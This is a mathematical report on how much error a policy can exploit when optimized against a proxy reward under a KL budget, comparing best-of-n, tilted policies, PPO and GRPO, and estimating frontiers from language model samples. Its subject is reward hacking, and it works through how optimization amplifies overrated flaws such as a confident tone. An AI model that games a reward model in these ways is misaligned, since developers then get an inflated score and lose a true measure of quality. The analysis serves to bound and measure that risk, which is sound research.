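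Best-of-n reaches 94% of the frontier for the Gaussian error and 80% for the exponential error. It falls short because it can't multiply the probability of any output by more than n. The tilted policy, which has no such cap, makes an exponential error of 12 about 4,800 times as likely as before, while best-of-1,000 makes it at most 1,000 times as likely. As n grows, best-of-n raises the exponential error by only about K + 0.58, whereas the frontier exceeds K by a logarithmic term that keeps growing.

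Filtering comes last in both rows, but the filter in the table needs 368 draws on average instead of 1,000. Beirami and colleagues study filtering as "rewind-and-repeat", which draws outputs until one passes a threshold. They also give a way to estimate its divergence when the acceptance rate is unknown. If the first acceptable output is draw number M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals the divergence on average.

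The cap on probabilities is a real protection when errors are heavy-tailed. Mroueh bounds several other divergences of best-of-n, including chi-squared, which is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). By the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound, selection can then raise the average error by at most

σ(n − 1)/√(2n − 1),

which is 22.3 standard deviations for 1,000 draws, however heavy the tail, provided that the variance is finite. For the Pareto error with tail t^(−2), whose variance is infinite, best-of-1,000 raises the average by 54, although ε(K) is infinite. Best-of-n can't produce the jackpot policies behind catastrophic Goodhart, because it makes an output more common only in proportion to the number of draws.

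*Soft Best-of-n* sampling gets closer to the frontier by choosing among the n candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the divergence of the tilted policy from this procedure is at most log(1 + c²/n), where c is the standard deviation of exp(λ × score) divided by its mean. For the three answers at λ = 1, c² is 31, so the bound is 0.27 nats with 100 candidates and 0.03 with 1,000. In the paper's own three-output example, ordinary best-of-n stays well below the frontier until n is about 50.

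### When best-of-n is a tilted policy

Several papers nevertheless describe best-of-n as nearly optimal, partly because they often measure success by the win rate, the probability of beating a random answer from the reference policy. The win rate is the average percentile, and percentiles cannot exceed 1, so extreme outputs count for little. When there are no ties, best-of-10 wins 90.9% of the time, and the best policy with the same divergence wins less than 0.1 percentage points more often.

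The same caution applies to Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of outputs (one plus a Poisson count with mean μ) and keeps the best. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* finds numerically that it is near-optimal. Its density at percentile x is (1 + μx)·exp(μ(x − 1)), which is close to exponential in x, the form of a tilted policy when the score is a percentile. But it can multiply an output's probability by at most 1 + μ, so it also falls short of the optimal tilted policy when the score has a long upper tail.

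Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, worked out exactly when best-of-n and the tilted policy coincide for a single draw without ties. Let F(x) be the probability that a reference output scores at most x. Best-of-n multiplies an output's density by n·F(x)^(n−1), while tilting multiplies it by a constant times exp(λx). The two agree only if

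F(x) = exp(λ(x − b)/(n − 1)) for x ≤ b,

where b is the highest possible score. This is an exponential distribution reversed and shifted. Scores cluster just below an upper limit and thin out exponentially below it.

Their example is an output y distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, with score log y. More generally, if a score x has maximum b and the shortfall b − x is exponential with mean s, best-of-n raises the average score by s(1 − 1/n) and is a tilted policy for every n, with λ = (n − 1)/s. An ordinary exponential error, which has its long tail on the high side, behaves very differently and is more worrying in a proxy.

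With finitely many outputs, best-of-n matches the tilted policy only approximately. Balasundaram and Rameshwar take d evenly spaced values of y, keep the logarithmic score, and find that best-of-n has a divergence of about n/(8(n − 2)d²) from the tilted policy when n is at least 4. For n = 10 and d = 100, this is about 0.000016 nats.

Best-of-n with random tie-breaking is also exactly a tilted policy when the error can take only two values, as with a single all-or-nothing flaw. In that case, every policy that favours the flaw without otherwise changing the output distribution is tilted. If the flaw normally appears in one output in a thousand, best-of-1,000 makes it appear in 63% of outputs. The true divergence is 3.71 nats, compared with 5.91 from the formula, and no policy with a divergence of 3.71 nats could make the flaw more common.

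### Errors that add up over a long output

So far the output has been a single object with a single error. Suppose instead that it consists of m tokens, drawn independently from the same distribution, and that its error is the sum of the tokens' errors. As with a batch of independent draws, the cumulant generating function of the total is mΛ(λ), where Λ belongs to one token. The frontier for the whole output is then

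inf over λ > 0 of (K + mΛ(λ))/λ = m·ε(K/m),

where ε is the frontier for one token. The best policy divides the budget equally among the tokens and tilts each one separately. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* makes the same observation for rewards, where tilting whole outputs and tilting tokens trace out the same curve.

What happens as outputs get longer depends on the budget. If it grows in proportion to length, K = mδ, the largest rise is m·ε(δ), so the average error per token can rise by the same amount at every length. If the total budget is fixed, each token gets only K/m nats. The small-budget approximation then applies, and the largest rise is about

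σ√(2mK) + κ₃K/(3σ²),

where σ and κ₃ are the standard deviation and third cumulant of one token's error. The first term grows with √m. The second, which comes from skew, doesn't grow at all.

As an example, let each sentence of an answer have an error of 0, 1 or 5, with the same probabilities as the three answers:

| Sentences | Largest rise, 1.95 nats in total | σ√(2mK) | Largest rise, 1.95 nats per sentence |
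|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.78 | 1.12 | 2.78 |
| 100 | 13.5 | 11.2 | 278 |
| 10,000 | 114 | 112 | 27,800 |

With a fixed total budget, the Gaussian formula is 60% too low for one sentence but 2% too low for 10,000 sentences. If the budget is instead fixed per sentence, the formula stays 60% too low at any length. The full rate function therefore matters for long additive outputs only when the budget grows with length.

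The KL budget of ordinary best-of-n depends on n and not on the length of the output, so for long outputs it falls under the fixed-budget case. The total error of a long output is nearly normal. Best-of-1,000 raises it by about 3.24 standard deviations, compared with 3.44 for the best policy with the same budget, and this gap remains as outputs get longer.

A developer who generates 18 complete answers of 100 sentences and keeps the one with the largest error uses at most 1.95 nats of KL divergence and can raise the total error by at most 13.5. If the developer instead generates 18 candidates for each sentence and keeps the one with the largest error, the amount of generated text is the same, but the total error rises by 137 and the divergence is 158 nats. A tilted policy could reach the same error with 72 nats, while best-of-n over whole answers would need more than 10³¹ answers.

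In practice, early choices in an answer affect what follows, so its pieces aren't independent. Even so, Beirami and colleagues say blockwise selection generally reaches similar tradeoffs between reward and KL with about a tenth as many draws.

### Best-of-n with exponentially many draws

For best-of-n to match a budget of mδ, n must grow exponentially with output length. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) showed that best-of-n then approaches the optimal policy in a certain sense. They work with reward, but the same argument applies to error.

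The paper first writes the optimal policy in closed form. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change this policy, so we can treat an output's score as the log of its probability under another distribution, q. The tilted policy is then proportional to p·q^λ, where p is the reference policy.

Their next lemma turns a small loss of reward into closeness between policies. If a policy stays within the budget and its average score is within η of the optimum, then

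KL(Q‖P_λ) ≤ λη.

This follows from the identity behind the change-of-measure inequality. That identity also gives the exact divergence between best-of-1,000 and the tilted policy, which use the same budget. For the Gaussian error, the shortfall is 0.20 and λ is 3.44, so the divergence is 0.67 nats. For the exponential error, it is 1.45 nats.

In the paper's three-token example, the reference policy gives the tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and q gives them 2/3, 1/9 and 2/9, so the first token has the best score and the second the worst. With a budget of 0.11 nats per token, λ is about 0.71 and the optimal probabilities are roughly 0.39, 0.16 and 0.45. On the triangle of all distributions over three tokens, this is the point where a line of constant reward just touches the boundary of the KL budget.

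For a sequence of m independent tokens, the optimal policy also draws each token independently, but best-of-n on whole sequences does not. In another example from the paper, with two tokens and two draws, the best token appears in the first position 33.4% of the time and in both positions 7.8% of the time. If the positions were independent, the second figure would be 11.2%. One very good token is often enough to get a sequence selected, so there is less need for the other to be good.

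Yang and colleagues then set the number of draws to N = exp(mδ). Their argument, put in terms of error, has four steps:

1. By the formula for the cost of best-of-n, its divergence is at most log N = mδ, so it stays within the budget.
2. A single draw has an average error per token of at least μ + x with probability roughly exp(−mΛ*(x)). Among the N draws, the expected number that do is therefore about exp(m(δ − Λ*(x))). If Λ*(x) is below δ, there are exponentially many, and if it is above δ, there are almost certainly none. The best draw must therefore have Λ*(x) close to δ, which means that x is close to ε(δ).
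3. By Sanov's theorem, the sequences that reach this average almost all have token frequencies close to those of the tilted policy.
4. Best-of-N thus raises the average error per token by almost as much as the optimal policy does. The closeness lemma, divided by m, then shows that the divergence between the two policies per token goes to zero.

By Step 2, best-of-n with exp(mδ) draws reaches the error at which the rate function equals δ. This is also the largest error any policy can reach with δ nats per token.

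The paper also proves a large deviation principle for the optimal policy, which describes how rarely the average score of one of its outputs strays from its usual value. If the usual rise is x₀ and the tilt is λ₀, the rate for a rise of x is

J(x) = Λ*(x) − Λ*(x₀) − λ₀(x − x₀).

This is the height of the rate function above its tangent line at x₀. For sentences with the three errors and λ₀ = 1, the probability that an answer from the tilted policy falls back to the reference average of 0.14 per sentence decays at a rate of 0.83 nats per sentence, so it is roughly exp(−83) for 100 sentences.

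### Tokens that depend on one another

Independent tokens are a poor model of text. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to Markov outputs, where each token's probability depends on the current context, and to scores that add up over adjacent pairs of contexts. A context can include several previous tokens, as long as the number of possible contexts is finite and the chain can move between them without getting stuck or cycling.

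Let P_ij be the probability of moving from context i to context j, and r_ij the score for that move. Let Λ(λ) be the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries P_ij exp(λr_ij). It replaces the cumulant generating function of a single token, except that the mean score has not been subtracted. Under the optimal policy, the average score per token is Λ′(λ), and the divergence per token is λΛ′(λ) − Λ(λ), as before.

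The optimal policy is Markov, although its transition probabilities change near the end of the output, where each choice has fewer later tokens to affect. Far from the end, they approach fixed values. Balasundaram and Rameshwar use a version of Sanov's theorem for the frequencies of pairs to find how rarely the reference policy produces a given average score. They then follow the same steps as Yang and colleagues and also find that the divergence per token between best-of-exp(mδ) and the optimal policy goes to zero as the output grows.

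The extension matters because a proxy can be far more exploitable when its errors persist from one sentence to the next. Suppose that 1% of sentences contain an overrated flaw. If the flaws occur independently, a budget of 0.01 nats per sentence can raise their frequency to 2.7%. Now suppose that flaws come in runs, with a 0.9 probability that a flawed sentence is followed by another. The long-run frequency is still 1%, but the same budget can raise it to 16%. The worst policy starts runs 4.5 times as often and makes each last about 42 sentences instead of 10. A developer who measured only the frequency of flawed sentences would miss the difference.

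### Small per token, but not in total

Yang and colleagues prove that the divergence between best-of-N and the optimal policy, divided by m, goes to zero. This is weaker than the "vanishingly small" divergence they describe in their introduction, because the total divergence could still grow, as long as it grows more slowly than m.

When the tokens' errors are independent and Gaussian, the standard approximation for the largest of many normal draws gives the total. With N = exp(mδ), it is about

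½ log(4πmδ) − 1.58 nats.

At δ = 0.1, this is 2.0 nats for 1,000 tokens and 5.4 nats for a million. The amount per token falls from 0.002 to about 0.000005 nats, but the total increases without limit. The half-logarithm comes from the factor of 1/√n in Cramér's original theorem, so other errors with a continuous part and a light enough tail behave the same way.

The two policies differ most visibly in how much their outputs vary. For 100 sentences with the three errors and a budget of 1.95 nats per sentence, the total error has a standard deviation of about 24 under the tilted policy and about 1.3 under best-of-N with N near exp(195). Best-of-N varies less because the best of so many candidates almost always has nearly the same total. A few dozen total errors would easily be enough to tell the policies apart, even though their sentences have almost the same average composition.

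This also shows that, for the average score, rare outcomes under best-of-N can't follow the same rate function J as under the optimal policy, contrary to what Yang and colleagues conjecture at the end of their analysis. Best-of-N falls noticeably below its usual level only if all exp(mδ) draws miss that level. The probability of this is doubly exponentially small, as a bound in Balasundaram and Rameshwar's proof confirms, while the probability of the same shortfall under the optimal policy is only exponentially small. Best-of-N is also less likely than the optimal policy to exceed its usual level by a given amount per token, because that probability decays at rate Λ*(x) − δ, which is larger than J(x).

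Numerical evidence of closeness at small sizes also needs care. In the three-token example, Yang and colleagues take sequences of 10 tokens and N = exp(1.1), or about 3, and call the average composition of best-of-3 "remarkably close" to the optimum for 1.1 nats. But best-of-3 uses at most log 3 − 2/3, or 0.43 nats. With that budget, no policy can raise the total reward by more than 1.87, while the optimum for 1.1 nats raises it by 3.02. Best-of-3 therefore achieves at most 62% of the optimum's gain in reward. Replacing log N − (N − 1)/N with log N makes no difference when the budget is very large, but here it more than doubles the budget.

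They also compared the policies for randomly chosen p and q, with a single draw from more than 1,000 outputs. The divergence never exceeded 0.01 nats for n up to 1,000, far below the 0.67 nats of the Gaussian case. The way q was generated may explain this. If q comes from drawing numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and rescaling them to sum to one, the score is the log of a uniform number plus a constant. Such a score has a reversed exponential distribution, the exceptional case in which best-of-n and the tilted policy agree. The experiment would then be evidence about one way of generating scores, not about reward models.

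Mroueh gives a bound for finite n when the score is bounded, but it becomes loose quickly. For the three answers with a budget of 1.95 nats and n = 7, the bound on the divergence between the two policies is about 350 nats, while the true divergence is 0.73 nats.

The number of draws is the more practical obstacle. At 0.1 nats per token, a 1,000-token output would require exp(100), or about 3 × 10⁴³, draws. The theorem explains why best-of-n and the tilted policy are related, but it can't by itself explain why best-of-n does well on long answers with only 16 or 64 draws. The single-draw comparison is more informative here, because a long additive score is roughly Gaussian, and for Gaussian scores best-of-n is fairly close to the frontier at any practical n.

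### Flaws that belong to the whole answer

All these results on length assume that the score is a sum over tokens or short contexts. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* makes the same assumption but acknowledges that the reward of a real language model "will almost certainly not be additive". Some flaws, such as padding or repetition, do accumulate, but others depend on the whole answer. For example, an argument may rest on one false premise, or a confident tone may make the reward model overrate everything that follows.

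The second kind of flaw changes how exploitable error scales with length. Suppose that 1% of answers have a tone that makes the reward model overrate every sentence by one point. Compare this with a flaw that is worth the same and also affects 1% of sentences, but occurs independently in each. With a total budget of 1.95 nats, the largest rises in error are:

| Sentences | Independent flaws | One tone for the whole answer |
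|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 5,600 |

When the error comes from a shared tone, the budget can raise the fraction of affected answers from 1% to 57% at any length, so the error grows in proportion to length even though the budget is fixed. The square-root law doesn't apply here because it relies on independent errors partly cancelling, and these sentences are all wrong together.

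A budget that grows with length has the opposite effect on this flaw. Once the policy has used log 100, or 4.61 nats, every answer has the tone and further divergence adds nothing. The independent flaws need 4.61 nats per sentence to saturate, or 461 nats for 100 sentences. A KL budget per token is therefore much too generous for flaws that a single early choice can trigger. The total divergence of the answer limits the damage from these flaws, and best-of-n can exploit them fully with a modest number of draws. Best-of-1,000 would select an answer with the overrated tone 99.996% of the time.

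## Frontiers estimated from language models

Every frontier so far in this report was computed from an error distribution with a known formula. Nobody has such a formula for a real language model, but anyone with access to the model and a scoring function can sample outputs and score them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used samples to estimate the frontier for reward, which has the same form as the frontier for error, and measured how close three common methods come to it.

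### An identity for the gain

Let r be the reward and β the coefficient of the KL penalty, so that the tilt parameter is 1/β. Recall that the gain of a tilted policy Q is the sum of the two KL divergences divided by the tilt parameter:

E_Q[r] − E_P[r] = β[KL(Q‖P) + KL(P‖Q)].

As the Gaussian case showed, this identity does not disprove the √KL scaling that Gao and colleagues had made familiar with their fitted curves. It sets no growth rate of its own, because β and KL(P‖Q) both change with the budget in ways that depend on the reward's distribution. Here are three rewards with variance 1, each at a budget of 10 nats:

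| Reward | β | KL(Q‖P) | KL(P‖Q) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.224 | 10 | 10 | 4.47 |
| Poisson count | 0.476 | 10 | 5.07 | 7.17 |
| Exponential | 1.079 | 10 | 1.68 | 12.6 |

The exponential reward has the smallest sum of divergences and the largest gain. So the identity is consistent with square-root growth, linear growth and anything in between. It does rule out a square-root law that holds for every reward, but Mroueh had already linked that law to the reward's tail.

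### Best-of-n, PPO and GRPO

Both divergences in the identity depend on the optimized policy, so it can't predict anything by itself. Reweighting gets round this. Draw N outputs from the reference policy, score them, and give output i the weight

w_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β).

The weighted average reward minus the unweighted average estimates the gain, and Σ w_i log(N·w_i) estimates KL(Q‖P). Repeating the calculation for many values of β traces the frontier without any training.

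Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for two tasks. In the first, Pythia-1B, a small open model, summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. In the second, the larger Zephyr-7B answered prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset for testing whether models give harmful answers. The researchers drew 10,000 outputs per prompt, scored them with a reward model the same size as the language model, and varied β from 0.01 to 10.

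They then compared the estimated frontier with best-of-n, for n up to 10,000, and with two reinforcement-learning algorithms that train against a KL penalty, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). These are the largest gains in reward within the range of divergence that the estimated frontier covers:

| | BeaverTails (up to 9.14 nats) | TL;DR (up to 7.96 nats) |
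|---|---|---|
| Estimated frontier | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |

Best-of-n reaches 98% of the frontier's maximum on one task and 99% on the other, while PPO and GRPO reach between 55% and 77%. The PPO figure for TL;DR comes from a noisy run that the paper left out of its main comparison; the run it used instead reached 0.187. The table compares maxima, which the methods may reach at different divergences, but the paper's plots show PPO and GRPO below the frontier at every budget tested.

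Poor tuning probably doesn't explain GRPO's shortfall on BeaverTails. Across 13 combinations of settings, its largest gain varied only from 1.89 to 2.12. PPO was much more sensitive, with gains from 0.92 to 2.08. Part of the gap may arise because the frontier assumes that the answers to each prompt are reweighted separately and exactly, whereas a trained model has to approximate all of those reweightings with one set of parameters.

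Best-of-n does better here than it would with Gaussian scores, for which best-of-100 reaches 93% of the frontier. One reason may be that real reward scores have a longer lower tail, as does the reversed exponential distribution, for which best-of-n is exactly optimal. Aouad and colleagues plotted a different reward model's scores on four prompts and found a longer lower tail on all four. The other reason is that the comparison is flawed at high divergence.

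### How far 10,000 samples reach

The estimate of KL(Q‖P) is the divergence of the weights from equal weights on N samples. Its maximum is log N, reached when one sample has all the weight. For 10,000 samples that is 9.21 nats, just above the point where the BeaverTails frontier stops. The TL;DR frontier stops earlier, at a divergence equivalent to sharing the weight equally among about 3.5 samples. Either several samples tied for the top score or the smallest β was still too large to concentrate the weight on one.

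At the far end, the estimated frontier is just the highest score among 10,000 draws, which is on average what best-of-10,000 achieves. The two have to agree there, whatever the true frontier is. With Gaussian scores, the highest of 10,000 draws averages 3.85σ above the mean. Best-of-10,000 uses 8.21 nats, and the true frontier at that budget is 4.05σ. Best-of-n would therefore look optimal when it is really 5% short. (A smaller bias may run the other way. The paper places the best-of-n points with an estimator that Beirami and colleagues conjecture to be too high on average, which would make best-of-n look slightly worse than it is.)

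For error, an estimate that is too low is dangerous, because a developer would use it as a guarantee. How low it is depends on the tail:

| Error | Highest possible estimate from 10,000 samples, on average | True ε(K) at 9.21 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 8.79 | 11.8 |
| Pareto, tail t^(−2) | 175 | infinite |

The estimates become unreliable well before the KL divergence reaches log N. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that estimating averages under Q from samples of P takes roughly exp(KL(Q‖P)) samples. More precisely, the log of the required number is the divergence, give or take a few standard deviations of log(Q/P) under Q. For a Gaussian reward that standard deviation is √(2K), so with a margin of one standard deviation, 10,000 samples are enough for only about 5.8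 nats. With far too few samples, the estimate typically leaves out the outputs that Q weights most heavily.

Even at small budgets, an estimate from sampled answers can miss rare flaws. Suppose one answer in 100,000 to some prompt has a one-point flaw. A sample of 10,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no flawed answer, and the estimated exploitable error is then zero at every budget. But a budget of 5 nats is enough to put the flaw in 49% of answers.

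Agreement between estimates from different sample sizes doesn't show that they are accurate. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that their frontiers for 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly overlap across most of the range, and concluded that about a thousand samples are enough. With the one-in-100,000 flaw, both estimates would usually be zero. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking instead whether the largest weight is a small share of the total, but they also give an example where this check fails because half of Q's probability lies on a single output that is too rare to appear in the sample.

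Other methods can estimate the probability of a rare flaw if developers know what to look for. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) concentrates sampling on partial answers that seem likely to lead to the flaw. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes sampling from a second model and correcting for the difference between the two models' probabilities. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the riskiest in a set up to a thousand times larger. In forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of its misuse estimates were within a factor of ten of the truth. That would be accurate enough here, because exploitable error depends on a flaw's frequency only through its logarithm. If the flaw above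 were ten times rarer, a KL budget of 5 nats could still put it in 41% of answers.

### From reward to error

The identity and the estimator work for any function of the output, so substituting the proxy error X for r gives an estimate of ε(K). Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove a version in which one score sets the weights and another measures the result. If the proxy score sets the weights and X measures the result, this version estimates the error that optimizing the proxy would exploit, which is usually less than ε(K).

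Both calculations need the true value of every sampled output. With 10,000 samples for each of 100 prompts, they would require a million careful human judgements. The frontier for reward needs only a reward model. A stronger reward model could replace the human judges, but its mistakes would then count as true value. The paper did not estimate a frontier for error.

Training data can't fill the gap either. Reward models usually learn from comparisons that record which of two answers people prefer, but not by how much. Suppose the answers to a prompt fall into two groups, such as helpful answers and refusals, and people only compare answers within a group. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that adding M to every score in the first group and subtracting M from every score in the second doesn't change the fit to the data. If each group makes up half of the reference policy's answers, a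 KL budget of 0.1 nats can then raise the average error by 0.44M. M can be any number, so even a perfect fit to such data puts no limit on exploitable error.

The same paper also includes a theorem that supports averaging several reward models. As the number k of models grows, the true reward from optimizing their average approaches the true reward from optimizing the true value directly, and the gap shrinks like 1/√k. The theorem assumes that the models' errors are independent and average out to zero on every output, so it doesn't cover mistakes that all the models share. For rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, its constant includes a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, so it gives no usable guarantee on the size of the gap.

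### Preference data as a second limit

The amount of preference data limits how much true reward a KL budget can buy. Aouad and colleagues study this with a simple model. There is a large collection of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent normal draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of them admissible as answers. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and the reference policy knows nothing about the rewards either. Then no policy with a KL budget of K can raise the average true reward by more than

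σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K is the Gaussian change-of-measure bound. The other part starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. The data say nothing about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ and choosing it gains nothing on average. The gain is therefore at most the expected maximum of about 2pM normal draws (or zero, if none of them is above average). Bounding that maximum with exponential averages gives

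inf over t > 0 of { log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2 } = σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

This is the Gaussian bound again, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K. The data act like a second budget, measured in nats.

The lower bound comes from using the comparisons to rank about √(2M) responses completely, then having the policy pick the best of a random subset of about e^K admissible ones. When K and log(p√(2M)) are both large, this policy gains about σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2, because log √M is half of log M.

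At this rate, the upper limit rises slowly as data are added. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 3.77σ to 5.16σ, and doubling to 600,000 would raise it by less than another 3%.

In their experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true rewards. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences between answers by Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with M from 600 to 300,000. They then took 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, applied best-of-n with each proxy, and recorded the highest average true reward at any n. For the smallest proxy, a constant plus a multiple of √(log M) fitted these peaks with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.992. R² was 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. Tilting the 8,192 answers instead of using best-of-n gave nearly the same results.

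The data clearly support slow growth but barely separate √(log M) from log M. Over this range of M, a straight line in log M differs from the square-root curve by only about 4% of the total rise. A statistical test did not distinguish the two for the smallest proxy, and log M fitted slightly better when the preference labels were noisy. With noiseless labels, the test favoured the square root for both larger proxies. Each point is a peak over n, so the fits test how reward depends on M, not on K.

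The model also describes the experiment only loosely. The test prompts were new, so none of their answers had appeared in a comparison. In the model, such answers offer no gain, but the real proxies produced gains because they generalize from one prompt to another. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for this ability, but they don't measure it. They recommend a KL budget of about log(pM). For M = 300,000, that is 12.6 nats if p is 1 but 8.0 if p is 0.01.

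Beyond that limit, a larger KL budget no longer increases true reward, though in the model it doesn't reduce it either. The proxy in the proof is the expected true reward given the data, so its error averages zero at every score, and a policy that optimizes it exploits no error. Trained reward models aren't guaranteed to have this property. Their scores can keep rising after true reward has reached its limit, and any further increase is error.
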